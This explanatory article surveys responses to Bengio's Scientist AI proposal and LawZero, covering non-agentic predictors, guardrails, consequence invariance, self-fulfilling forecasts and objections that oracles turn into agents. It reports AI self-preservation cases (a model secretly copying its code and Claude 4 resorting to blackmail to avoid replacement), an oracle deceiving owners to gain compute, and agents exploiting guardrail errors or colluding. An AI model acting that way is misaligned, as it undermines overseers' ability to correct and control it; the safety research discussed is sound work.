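# How researchers, AI companies and governments have received the Scientist AI proposal

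## What was proposed, and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

Scientist AI is a design for a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. The idea came from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award and is the most cited living scientist in any field. He sketched it in a blog post in May 2023 and set it out at length with twelve co-authors in February 2025. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the full system, which does not exist yet.

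Bengio's proposal responds to the leading AI companies' efforts to build agents, systems that plan and act for themselves across most of the tasks that people do. He fears that sufficiently capable agents will escape human control, so he wants to build AI that is intelligent but has no goals. Most of the debate is about whether intelligence can be separated from goals, and whether a system without goals would be safe or useful enough to matter.

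### Agents, oracles and a weather model

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcome. A weather model is non-agentic, meaning that it does not choose its outputs for their effects on the world. It takes in readings of pressure, temperature and wind and puts out, say, a 70% chance of rain. Nothing in the program favours rain over sunshine, and it cannot cause either. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the same point about forecasting models.

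*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency down into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, even if they are highly intelligent. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that only learns to fit its data does not, but an engineer who gives one class double weight introduces a preference. On this account, an AI system needs all three properties to become dangerous in the way Bengio fears, so removing one should be enough to prevent that danger. Scientist AI is designed without goal-directedness and, as a second safeguard, its affordances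 are limited to reporting probabilities.

An AI system restricted to answering questions is called an oracle. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in 2012, and Bengio's group acknowledges that Scientist AI resembles it. An oracle's answers change what people do, so an oracle with a hidden goal could use its answers to pursue that goal. A question-and-answer format therefore does not prove that a system is non-agentic.

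Scientist AI changes both stages of the training used for today's language models, because either stage could give a model hidden goals. In the first stage, models learn to predict text that people wrote for their own purposes, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. In the second, developers reward the models for responses that evaluators like, and so for their effect on a reader. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit agency" for the resulting goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

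### How the system answers a question

The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In a toy example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". An ordinary language model instead computes how likely different words are to come next in a text, which depends on what people tend to write.

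The training data are much the same texts that companies already use, but software first sorts each item into one of two forms. Almost everything that people have said or written becomes a communication act, a record that someone said X, with whatever is available about the author, place and date. A far smaller set, made up of direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of programs that someone has run, takes a factual form. The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 goes into the factual set. "Red is the best color" becomes a communication act because it expresses a taste, and so does a forecast that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035, because it is not yet known to be true or false. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, call this sorting contextualization. They give the example of Ptolemy, who wrongly wrote that the Sun revolves around the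 Earth. A system can safely learn from the record that he wrote this, because the record is true even though his claim is false.

Training then pushes the network to explain these records. Bengio's standard example, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, is the flat Earth. A language model trained to continue text becomes more likely to repeat the claim with each page that contains it. The Predictor treats each page as a fact about its author, and "the Earth is flat" is one hypothesis about why the author wrote it. Training forces the network to assign probabilities to that hypothesis and to rivals, such as the hypothesis that a group of people share a false belief. The shared false belief gets a higher probability because it explains the pages and also fits the other data about the planet.

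"Comes out ahead" has an exact meaning here. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities given to competing explanations once the evidence is in. For an explanation H and data D,

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × 2^(−L)

where P(D | H) measures how well H predicts the data and L is the length of H in bits, written out in some chosen language. Each extra bit halves an explanation's starting weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. To answer a question, an ideal system would take the answer that each explanation implies and average them all by posterior weight. No computer can run through every possible explanation, so the plan is to train a network that approximates the average. In the February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues conceded that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than those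 of leading AI systems.

The user's question is put in the factual form (whether X is true) rather than the communication form (what a person is likely to say about X). The network can answer directly, or more slowly with the help of a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements. The Predictor then assigns each statement a probability. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch. If the steps look probable, confidence in the conjecture rises, and the user can read the sketch.

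Before anything reaches the user, the Scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, runs a check called the guardrail. It estimates the probability that a proposed action or answer causes harm, and blocks it if that probability is above a set threshold. LawZero gives the example of a query about whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. The Scaffold then has the Predictor estimate the chance that releasing this figure would lead to an event on the designers' list of harms, and the chance of the same event after withholding it. Releasing the figure carries a 30% risk, which is far too high for a toxin, so the user gets the word "noprediction". The formal version of the check compares the odds of harm in the two cases. If the risk after withholding the figure were 1%, for instance, releasing it would multiply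 the odds of harm by about 42.

Two parts of this pipeline are still largely undemonstrated. First, the 2026 paper lists requirements for the sorting software but gives no finished algorithm. Second, verified facts are scarce outside mathematics and the sciences, so the network has to learn what "X is true" means for history or psychology mostly from records of people talking. Bengio and colleagues assume it can do this, and they treat that assumption as one that experiments still have to validate.

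### Consequence invariance

Contextualization is meant to stop a model from copying the goals of human writers. Goals could also arise from the way the model's predictions are scored, so the design has a separate rule, called consequence invariance, that training never rewards or penalises a prediction for its effects on the world.

LawZero illustrates the danger with a player in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to forecast a match correctly and can do so by predicting a defeat and then throwing the game. An AI system could similarly make its own forecasts come true if its developers reward it for forecasts that prove correct after release. The Predictor's score depends only on how well it fits a fixed dataset and on the prior preference for short explanations. This rule also excludes less obvious feedback, such as training several versions and keeping the one that forecast best after people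 had begun to act on the answers. Developers may add later outcomes to the dataset for a new training run, as ordinary observations.

The Predictor can still forecast consequences, and the guardrail depends on its doing so. Forecasting is harder when publishing a forecast may change the outcome, as with an election. For these cases, Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking conditional questions of the form "If the system were to answer q, how probable would the event be?" Training covers many values of q and does not reward an answer for making itself true. If several answers would each come true once published, explicit rules outside the network determine which one is chosen. They say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

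Consequence invariance is a property of the training process, and an outsider with access to the code and data could in principle check it. That check would not show that the finished network has no goals. The 2026 safety case argues for this separately, on the grounds that dangerous networks would be rare. A randomly initialised network has no coherent aims, it argues, and a dangerous one would need many coordinated errors, which nothing in the training signal favours.

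### Three uses

In the February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues named three uses for the system, one of which is to speed up science. Scientist AI would maintain several theories that fit the existing data and propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would run the experiments, the results would be added to the data, and the cycle would repeat. Bengio and colleagues offer this as evidence that even experimental research does not require an agent.

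Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail around agents that other developers build. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the action is blocked. Under the proposal, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because a more capable agent might find ways around it. The plan was to begin by fine-tuning an existing language model, so the guardrail could be ready before the other uses. However, an early version would inherit the tendency to imitate humans that the full design is meant to avoid, so its safety assurances would be weaker.

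The remaining use is research on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Scientists would ask the system whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. An untrusted agent in the same role might supply code with back doors that nobody can detect. Bengio's group would eventually want a safe one to defend against a rogue system that someone else has built.

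### The versions, by date

Readers have reacted to at least six versions of the proposal.

- May 2023: Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, introduced the basic idea of an AI that builds theories and answers questions while people do the acting.
- February to August 2024: Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, added a rule of caution, to reject any action for which some plausible hypothesis predicts major harm; Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, then presented a paper with six co-authors that turned the rule into mathematical upper bounds on risk.
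- February 2025: Bengio and colleagues supplied the analysis of agency, a full research plan and the three uses.
- June 2025: the launch of LawZero gave the plan an organisation and a staff.
- March 2026: Fornasiere and colleagues put contextualization and consequence invariance at the centre, and separated a free-ranging generator of ideas from the neutral estimator that judges them.
- July 2026: Bengio and colleagues published a formal safety case, an argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

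Bengio (2025), in *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, presented a safety case to a reading group on 2 October 2025, nine months before the paper's release. The paper came out with LawZero's announcement of 2 July 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and a text of it dated 14 July followed.

The launch of LawZero on 3 June 2025 is the one entry in the list that added little new theory. According to LawZero (2025), the organisation had more than 15 researchers and had developed inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, which remained its operating partner. It was set up as a nonprofit to insulate its work from market and government pressure. Its first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio said he was responding to the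 behaviour of existing agents. He cited an experiment in which a model about to be replaced secretly copied its code into the new version's system, and a report that Anthropic's Claude 4 could resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced. He compared his alternative to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

The proposal's position on agency changed between these versions. In 2023 Bengio suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless they were proved safe. The cautious system of February 2024 chose actions and rejected harmful ones. The 2025 paper returned to a strictly non-agentic core that could monitor other people's agents, and by the launch that June Bengio was also writing about safe agents built on the same foundation. In the later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described an agentic Scientist AI as the next step after the guardrail. He acknowledged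 that he could have communicated this better, because he had talked mostly about the non-agentic part.

The test for blocking an action also changed. Suppose the evidence leaves two explanations of how a new chemical behaves. One is 90% probable and predicts no harm, and the other is 10% probable and predicts certain harm. Under the February 2024 rule, the second explanation is enough to block the action if 10% counts as plausible. Averaging over both explanations instead gives a 10% risk, and whether the action is blocked depends on the threshold the designers set. The 2025 paper used elements of both approaches. The 2026 safety case compares the estimated risk of answering with the estimated risk of staying silent. Bengio listed excessive caution among the open problems in 2024, and the criticism that the guardrail is paralysing may be true of one version but not another.

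Bengio's claims have also narrowed. In 2023 he hoped to "completely avoid" the problem of aligning an AI's goals with human ones, but the safety case covers only hidden goals within the Predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of any agent built on the Predictor.

Each reaction therefore has to be read against the version of the proposal it addressed. For example, a 2023 objection that the plan offers nothing to people who want agents came before the guardrail and the agentic extension. The reactions include written arguments, technical scrutiny, public endorsements, company decisions, grants, official reports and surveys, and these are evidence of different things. A proof or an experiment bears on whether the design would work, while a signature or a grant shows only that someone thinks it worth supporting.

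## Arguments that a question-answering AI is not safe by itself

Bengio published his first sketch of the proposal on 7 May 2023. By the next day, readers on AI safety forums were comparing it with tool AI, an older name for AI that informs or assists people but does not act on its own. One of them thought Bengio had reached the same position that Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, had held ten years before, and hoped that similar counterarguments would persuade Bengio.

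Many of the later objections to Scientist AI also come from that older debate. Most of them concern what could still go wrong even if the system answers truthfully.

### The debate of 2012

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed the problem that an oracle can affect the world through the people who read its answers. They reviewed ways of controlling an oracle, from physical isolation to shaping its motivation, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

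In May of the same year Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds the best route by some measure, such as travel time, and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a far more powerful AI could work the same way, by calculating the best action, explaining the calculation and leaving the decision to its user.

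Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied the following month that a driver can look at a route and see roughly what following it would involve, but a plan from a superhuman planner might have consequences that its user would never think to ask about. He argued that a program could pick out the important consequences only if it had been taught what people consider important, and that teaching this to a machine was already a central difficulty in building a safe agent.

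The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen added an economic argument in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI needs a person to approve each step, which takes time and money, so its owners have a reason to let it act directly. In May 2023, one reader recommended the essay as the best response to Bengio.

Another reader asked what was supposed to make an AI scientist safe. It could be the system's inability to act, its lack of any motive to do harm, or both. The February 2025 paper relied on both, with the lack of goals as the main safeguard. The distinction matters because people who carry out a system's suggestions are acting on its behalf, so limits on what the system itself can do give them little protection.

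### True answers that are dangerous to follow

A critic of the 2025 paper gave the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer. A correct answer would be a series of steps, and one might be to build an AI agent that does the research. Anyone who followed that answer would be creating the kind of system that Bengio wants to avoid. In the comments on a summary of the paper posted by Bengio and colleagues, another reader imagined a user who asks what code to put into a robot and then installs whatever comes back. The user could also be a machine. In 2023, one person pointed out that a rogue agent would not need to be very capable if it could question a scientist AI.

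In the current design the Predictor only rates statements such as "these steps would cure this cancer", so the user or the part of the system that generates ideas has to propose the steps. Fornasiere and colleagues do not hold the idea generator to the same safety standard as the Predictor, because the Predictor checks everything the generator produces. How dangerous a plan is to its reader therefore depends on which questions about it the Scaffold sends to the Predictor. If the only question is whether the plan would work, the cancer example still applies.

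The guardrail adds a question about harm, such as how likely releasing the plan is to lead to an uncontrolled agent. For a version open to the public, Fornasiere and colleagues think two further restrictions may be enough. Users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask what an agent would do. The second rule would exclude asking how an expert chemist in the user's position would make LSD, which is a way to request instructions by asking for a prediction.

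The guardrail judges answers one at a time, and in the 2026 safety case Bengio and colleagues point out that many answers, each acceptable alone, could add up to something harmful. Suppose that each of 100 answers multiplies the odds of a disaster by 1.05, and that the guardrail blocks only answers that multiply the odds by 1.10 or more. Every answer would pass, but if the effects accumulate, the odds would end up about 130 times as high as at the start. So even with an ideal Predictor behind this guardrail, the safety case has to assume that the total risk stays within limits. Bengio and colleagues suggest sharing a fixed risk budget among all the answers, but they have not worked out how to set it.

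A defender of the proposal in the 2025 discussion replied that a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to bring about an outcome, even if people try to prevent it. If the agent knows that its user always does the opposite of what it recommends, it will recommend the opposite of what would achieve its goal. An oracle's answer depends on a criterion such as truth, and stays the same whatever the user intends to do with it. On this view, a bad plan from an oracle is more like an error in a textbook than an attempt to work against the user. The defender considered an oracle that writes plans much less worrying than one that software connects to the world in a continuous loop.

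The person on the other side mostly agreed, but thought that plans were only "plausibly but not certainly" the lesser danger. Another participant asked whether a system trained purely for truth could still push the world in some direction when people use its answers in the most obvious way, as with the robot code. The textbook comparison does not settle this, because someone who searches through thousands of true statements for the plan most likely to succeed is selecting for an outcome, even though no single answer was chosen for its effects.

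Other critics worried more about the people asking the questions. One argued in a 2023 reply that a tool can do great harm in the hands of people with poor ethics, and that an AI with superhuman moral judgement might do better as an agent. After Bengio's 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, one listener hoped that people would ask a slightly superhuman Scientist AI whether their strategy for controlling superintelligence would fail, and would stop if it put the probability of failure at 88.5%. Another expected a few sensible people to do that while many others asked it how to build superintelligence. This listener also expected some of the rest to build it despite that estimate, before someone more reckless did.

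Bengio does not claim to have a technical answer to deliberate misuse. In the interview he said that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail. He looks to regulation and international agreements to protect against such people.

### Rewards for accurate forecasts

Another old objection is that training an oracle to be accurate gives it an incentive to interfere with the world. Suppose a system earns one point for each correct answer over its whole working life, and gets 60% of its answers right. If it gives one false answer that persuades its owners to buy more computing power, it might get 90% of the next 1,000 answers right. It would lose one point for the false answer and gain about 300 from the later ones.

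Bengio described this objection himself in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He said earlier researchers had assumed that the only way to train an oracle was to reward it for good predictions in the future. Such a system could improve its predictions by deceiving people to get a larger computer, or by making the world simpler. His extreme example was a world in which humans have killed each other, which would be much easier to predict.

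He replies that the Predictor is fitted only to past data, under a rule called consequence invariance. In the example, the 1,000 later questions never enter the score, so the lie brings no benefit, and no answer can alter a dataset that already exists. If the developers add later outcomes to the data for a new training run, the old network receives no credit for having caused them.

One commenter on the 2025 paper thought the contrast with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions, would not hold for highly capable systems. The commenter expected a sufficiently powerful system to form hypotheses about itself. Errors in its model of the world might then have the same effect as a persistent goal, even if the system had no hidden aims. A system trained to predict deceptive agents might also apply what it had learned to its own behaviour. Several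 models of the world might also fit all the data but give different answers to questions that nobody can check. A superintelligent system could choose between those models, and people might be unable to tell that it was choosing.

The defender answered by placing training methods on a scale, according to how strongly they push a system toward agency. At one end is a system that learns from a company's share price, acting many times a second over several years. Any capable system trained that way would almost certainly be a powerful agent. The reinforcement learning used on today's language models is much further down the scale, because the tasks are shorter and have less contact with the outside world. Scientist AI is near the other end, where the training signal depends on the outputs themselves and hardly at all on their effects. The defender accepted that an agent might still arise by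 accident, since nobody understands these networks well enough to rule it out, but saw no reason to think this equally likely at every point on the scale. The critic replied that the proposals probably did push away from agency, and that the direction was promising. The two still disagreed about how strong that push is, and whether the protections would hold against a system more capable than the people checking it.

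A third participant questioned the scale itself. A method that produces less agency for a given amount of computing power may also produce less ability. If competition forces developers to reach a certain level of ability, they will need more computing power, which could bring back some of the agency. The participant gave the extreme case of choosing a network's settings at random until they happened to fit the data. That procedure does not reward any outcome in the world, yet few people would think it safer. The participant doubted that anyone could work out the net effect without experiments.

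Bengio's design addresses the worry about choosing between models of the world. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a case in which two theories fit every past observation equally well. The system averages over both and has no drive to run an experiment that would separate them. An ideal Predictor would therefore not have to choose, but an actual network only approximates the ideal, so the critic's point applies where the network differs from it.

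Bengio bases that difference on the argument that dangerous networks are rare. Bengio (2025) argued in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows) that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. This claim is separate from the one about past data and needs its own evidence.

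### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some predictions change what they predict, which machine learning researchers call performative prediction. The usual example is an election. Suppose voters trust a system so much that many of them follow its forecast. If it gives candidate A a 90% chance of winning, A's real chance becomes 90%, and if it gives A 20%, the real chance becomes 20%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the system should publish. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that at this point the system is "starting to have agency through its prediction".

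An older remedy in the oracle debate was to pass each answer through a filter with a tiny chance of erasing it. Developers would train the system to be right in the rare cases where the answer was erased and nobody read it, so influencing readers would not help it. In their February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed a related idea, which was to ask the AI for predictions about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. As a second check, another copy of the system would withhold any answer likely to influence an event such as an election.

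One commenter objected that this approach fails if AI systems collude. Removing one system from the imagined world does not help much if others still give answers there, because each could shape events to benefit the rest. Even without collusion, a forecast for a world in which nobody reads it may be wrong for the world in which people do. For example, a warning about a bank run could affect whether the run happens.

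The 2026 safety case includes the act of publishing in the question. The Predictor estimates A's chance of winning if the system publishes 90%, and makes a separate estimate for 20%. Each of these questions has a single correct answer, so the Predictor has nothing to choose. The choice of what to publish passes to the Scaffold, which looks for a number q that satisfies

q = P(event | the system publishes q)

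In the election example both 0.9 and 0.2 satisfy this condition, but in other cases no number does. A traffic forecast could be one such case. If the system gives a jam more than a 50% chance, drivers might stay at home, and the real chance would fall to 10%. If it publishes 50% or less, they might all set out, and the real chance would be 90%. Bengio and colleagues propose that in such cases the Scaffold should publish a number that comes as close as possible to satisfying the condition. In the traffic example that number is 50%, which is still 40 percentage points below the real chance.

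When several forecasts would each come true if issued, someone has to choose between them, and LawZero's account of how to do this changed during 2026. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits the system to least about the future. By July, Bengio and colleagues also allowed the Scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, as long as the rule is explicit and people can audit it. The later rule is probably safer, but it selects a forecast for its effects. In a close election, whoever writes the rule could influence who wins. The system can avoid that only by withholding the forecast, which may also have some effect.

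The safety case also contains a small model that shows how far forecasts could steer events while remaining accurate. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The system publishes the probability that the next move will be upward, and publishing any figure between 25% and 75% makes that the true probability. If the system forecasts 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10, the number will drift towards 10 and stay near it, and every forecast will have been correct.

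A network that satisfies the formal version of consequence invariance cannot do this. The model stays the same when positive and negative are swapped, so the forecasts must too. A network that pulls the number towards 10 when it is positive must therefore pull it equally hard towards −10 when it is negative. It can still hold the number near one of the two, but it cannot drive the number to 10 from every starting point. Bengio and colleagues note an exception. The swap leaves zero unchanged, so a network could steer the number towards zero without breaking the rule. They also require this symmetry of the training process and do not assume that every network it produces will have it. Conditioning on publication gives each question a definite answer, but the protection against steering is weaker where the world has no such symmetry.

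### From an oracle to an agent

A reader who generally liked the 2023 proposal thought that AI development should go no further than systems like Bengio's, but worried that going further would take only a tiny step. Someone could put an AI scientist inside a program like AutoGPT, which called a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged the risk in their 2025 paper, writing that a bad actor could ask the system how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again.

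The conversion takes very little code. Suppose a company's payment service has crashed and a scaffold has to restore it. The scaffold lists three possible actions and asks the Predictor how likely each one is to restore the service and how likely it is to cause serious harm. The figures here are invented.

| Action | Chance of success | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one server | 0.30 | 0.001 |
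| Undo the latest update | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| Switch off the security checks | 0.80 | 0.04 |

A scaffold that always picks the action most likely to succeed will switch off the security checks. With a harm threshold of 0.01, the guardrail blocks that action because its estimated probability of harm is 0.04, and the scaffold undoes the update instead. The scaffold then adds the result to the context and starts again. The Predictor has only estimated six probabilities, but the system as a whole is pursuing a goal. Bengio and colleagues agree that such a system may be agentic even if its Predictor is not. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar system in which a scaffold proposes a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer compares the forecasts with safety thresholds before the patch goes ahead.

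A commenter on the 2025 paper argued that finding some description under which a system is not an agent tells us little. The commenter gave the example of a program that only classifies chess moves by quality, which is easy to train. If someone plays whichever move it rates highest, the program has become a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed.

The defender replied that developers can choose whether to add the feedback loop, and that this is an important difference from a system trained to be an agent from the start. The critic was less sure that they could easily choose not to. Any process by which an oracle's answers regularly affect the world might accidentally produce some kind of agent, even without a feedback loop. A firm whose staff routinely approve the highest-scoring option would come close to creating one without having decided to.

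The example also leaves out how risk accumulates over many steps, since the threshold of 0.01 applies to each action separately. If a scaffold takes 100 actions, each with an independent risk just under the limit, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 63%. Keeping the total near 1% would require a threshold of about 0.0001 per action.

Searching through many options also makes the guardrail's mistakes matter more. Suppose it wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000. A scaffold that considers three actions will probably never encounter such a mistake, but one that considers a million harmful actions will find about a hundred that pass, and it may choose them because they work so well. Bengio raised a version of this problem in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that a capable agent that learns how a separate guardrail responds can find the cases the guardrail gets wrong,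 much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. He called a fully adversarial contest between them hopeless, because no neural network is free of errors.

### The agentic Scientist AI

The February 2025 paper presented turning the system into an agent mainly as something that bad actors might do. In the interview on 16 April 2026, Bengio presented a version of this as the next stage of his own research. Wiblin reminded him that critics had complained that the system would be too easy to turn into an agent, and asked whether he now planned to do exactly that while keeping some of the safety. Bengio said yes, and added that he could have explained his position on agency better.

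The agentic version begins in the same way as the payment example. The system obtains the probability that each possible action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and uses these probabilities to choose what to do. Bengio's main addition is to train a single neural network both to propose actions and to estimate their harm. Developers can then avoid training it towards actions for which the harm estimates are unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system could reject an action if the harm estimate was too uncertain. Bengio hopes that these measures will stop the part that proposes actions from exploiting errors in the harm estimates.

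The network would learn about actions from records of what other agents did and what happened afterwards, without needing rewards for its own successes. Bengio said the mathematics for the Predictor could be adapted to the agent. Either version would then have only an exponentially small chance of achieving a harmful goal that a randomly initialised network could reach only by extraordinary luck.

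Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents to future work, and the mathematics published so far does not cover it. They also point out that the guardrail compares answering with staying silent, on the assumption that silence is the cautious option. For an agent, doing nothing is not always cautious. A system driving a car, for example, needs a safe action to fall back on, and its designers have to decide what that is.

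The new plan, an agentic version of Scientist AI, has had few detailed responses. 80,000 Hours, in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), said that until recently the biggest practical objection had been that the world wants agents and Scientist AI was not one. The agentic version addresses that objection, but it does not by itself address the forum critics' objection that converting Scientist AI into an agent would be dangerous. One listener to the interview was sceptical of the overall strategy and did not see how a system that learns only by prediction could match agents trained by reinforcement learning. Another expected a Scientist AI to end with everyone dead, but called it a better starting point than the alternatives. Neither discussed the joint training that is supposed to keep the agent safe.

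Bengio now accepts his critics' point that a question-answering AI is easy to turn into an agent, and his plan depends on it. He has also moved away from his 2023 hope of avoiding the alignment problem. An agentic Scientist AI needs a goal, a definition of harm and a level of acceptable risk, and people have to supply all three. He still disagrees with the critics about what follows. In his design, the goal is written down where people can inspect it, and the estimates of harm come from a network that has no stake in the result. If that network is as honest as he expects, this is a real advantage over an agent whose goals developers have to infer from its behaviour.

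The definition of harm is harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They add that the Predictor does not need a perfect one, because the definition affects only the guardrail. The definition is more likely to fail in an agent, which searches for actions that succeed and also pass the harm check. Such a search tends to find whatever the definition has missed. Bengio replied in the interview that he does not rely on a formula for harm. The designers describe it in ordinary language, and if the description has several plausible meanings, the system becomes less certain and will probably refuse. Although this helps when the description is vague, it does not address harms that nobody thought to describe.

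## Arguments that an AI which does not act will learn less and arrive too late

Some critics accept that Scientist AI might be safe but doubt that it would make much difference. They expect a system that never acts to know less than one that does. They also expect companies to build dangerously capable agents before LawZero has a full-scale model.

### Correlation and cause

The critic of the 2025 paper who raised the cancer example also thought that the plan would produce a poor scientist. The critic argued that good science involves seeking out information, so a group that forbids its AI to do this will always trail the groups that allow it. The critic also drew on causal inference, the field that the computer scientist Judea Pearl pioneered, to argue that a system cannot learn what causes what from observations alone. It also needs either some initial causal assumptions or the ability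 to act on the world.

In an invented survey of 1,000 people, 400 of the 500 who take sleeping pills sleep badly, compared with 100 of the 500 who take none. The pills may disturb sleep, bad sleep may lead people to take pills, or stress could cause both. The survey would give the same numbers if half the people were stressed, and about 89% of them took pills and 89% slept badly, compared with 11% of the others in each case. The three explanations differ only in what they predict would happen if someone intervened.

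| Explanation | Bad sleepers now | If doctors withdraw the pills | If something relieves the stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills cause bad sleep | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Bad sleep leads to pills | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stress causes both | 50% | 50% | 11% |

Each explanation gives the survey data the same probability, so a Bayesian system cannot learn which one is right from the survey, however many people respond. Only its prior preference for short explanations separates them. Suppose this prior gives the first two explanations 40% each and the longer stress explanation 20%. An ideal Predictor would then average the three and forecast that 38% of people will sleep badly once doctors withdraw the pills, a figure that none of the explanations predicts. The forecast reflects the Predictor's uncertainty, but it is not much use to a doctor.

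The critic saw a contradiction in training a system on conditional probabilities, which only describe what tends to occur together, when Bengio's group wants it to build causal models. The method that lets an AI discover new causal relationships by trying things is reinforcement learning, which Bengio distrusts most.

A commenter agreed that a system needs causal assumptions but thought they were easier to obtain than the critic allowed. The commenter argued that causes generally come before their effects and that people's claims about what caused what are usually right, so an AI can start from those claims. The critic replied that timing would not solve much, and that a system which gathers causal claims from human writing is an index of existing knowledge, not a scientist.

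If dated records show that people slept badly before they took any pills, the pills cannot have started the problem. Stress could still be the cause, and ruling it out takes a different kind of evidence.

In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues assume that no cause is dated later than its effect. They also require that the dataset, as it grows, reveal as much about the true causal model as all the observable facts together could. The accuracy argument needs this condition, but they do not show that the existing written record meets it. The critic is in effect questioning that condition.

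### Learning from other people's experiments

Bengio replied in the interview with 80,000 Hours that the system could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. If a hospital has given pills to randomly chosen patients and published the results, the Predictor can use those results to test the pill explanation without giving anyone a pill. The critic's argument holds for data in which nobody intervened, but the scientific literature reports many interventions. The argument still applies to questions on which nobody has run the right experiment, which are the ones people most want a scientist to answer.

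For these, Bengio separates making the best prediction from the available evidence from deciding what evidence to collect next. He says a good probabilistic predictor can help with the second task by estimating expected information gain, the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about the competing theories:

expected gain = H(T) − E[H(T | outcome)]

Here H(T) is the present uncertainty about the theories T, measured in bits, and the last term is the average uncertainty left after the result. In the sleep example, the uncertainty starts at 1.52 bits. The expected gain is 0.97 bits for withdrawing the pills from a large group, 0.72 for relieving stress and zero for repeating the survey, so the system would recommend withdrawing the pills. If people then slept no better, it would need another experiment to choose between the two remaining explanations.

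In their February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose training a generator to suggest informative experiments more often than uninformative ones, because real research offers too many possible experiments to list and score. The generator would learn from simulated examples. To produce them, the system picks a theory it rates as plausible, simulates the result of a candidate experiment as if that theory were true, and calculates how much the result would reveal. A guardrail screens the suggested experiments for danger, and people carry them out. The scores depend on the theories the system already has, so they leave out the chance that an experiment will turn up something none of those theories predicted.

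If this works, the remaining objection is about speed. A clinical trial takes months no matter who designs it, so waiting for a person to approve it adds little time. An agent debugging a program can try a change, read the error message and try again within seconds. A system that has to go through a person for every such test would fall far behind.

Learning from the results also takes time. Bengio said developers would currently have to retrain or fine-tune the system to build in new observations, although they could also supply the observations along with a question. He hopes to borrow from company and university research on continual learning, which aims to let a model keep learning after its initial training. One reader of the 2025 paper expected a system without a feedback loop to become less accurate as the world changed. Periodic retraining would limit this but would not let the system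 learn through rapid trial and error, as an agent can.

Bengio also said that an agent built on the Predictor could choose its own experiments with the goal of gaining information, subject to a guardrail against harm. That would answer much of the objection about learning, but he acknowledged that the project would then involve agents. The 2025 paper had already warned that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with the source of its information, and proposed excluding such tampering from the experiments the system could consider. Greater reliance on active learning to keep up therefore leaves the design less able to rely on being non-agentic for safety.

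### Better reasoning or less practical skill

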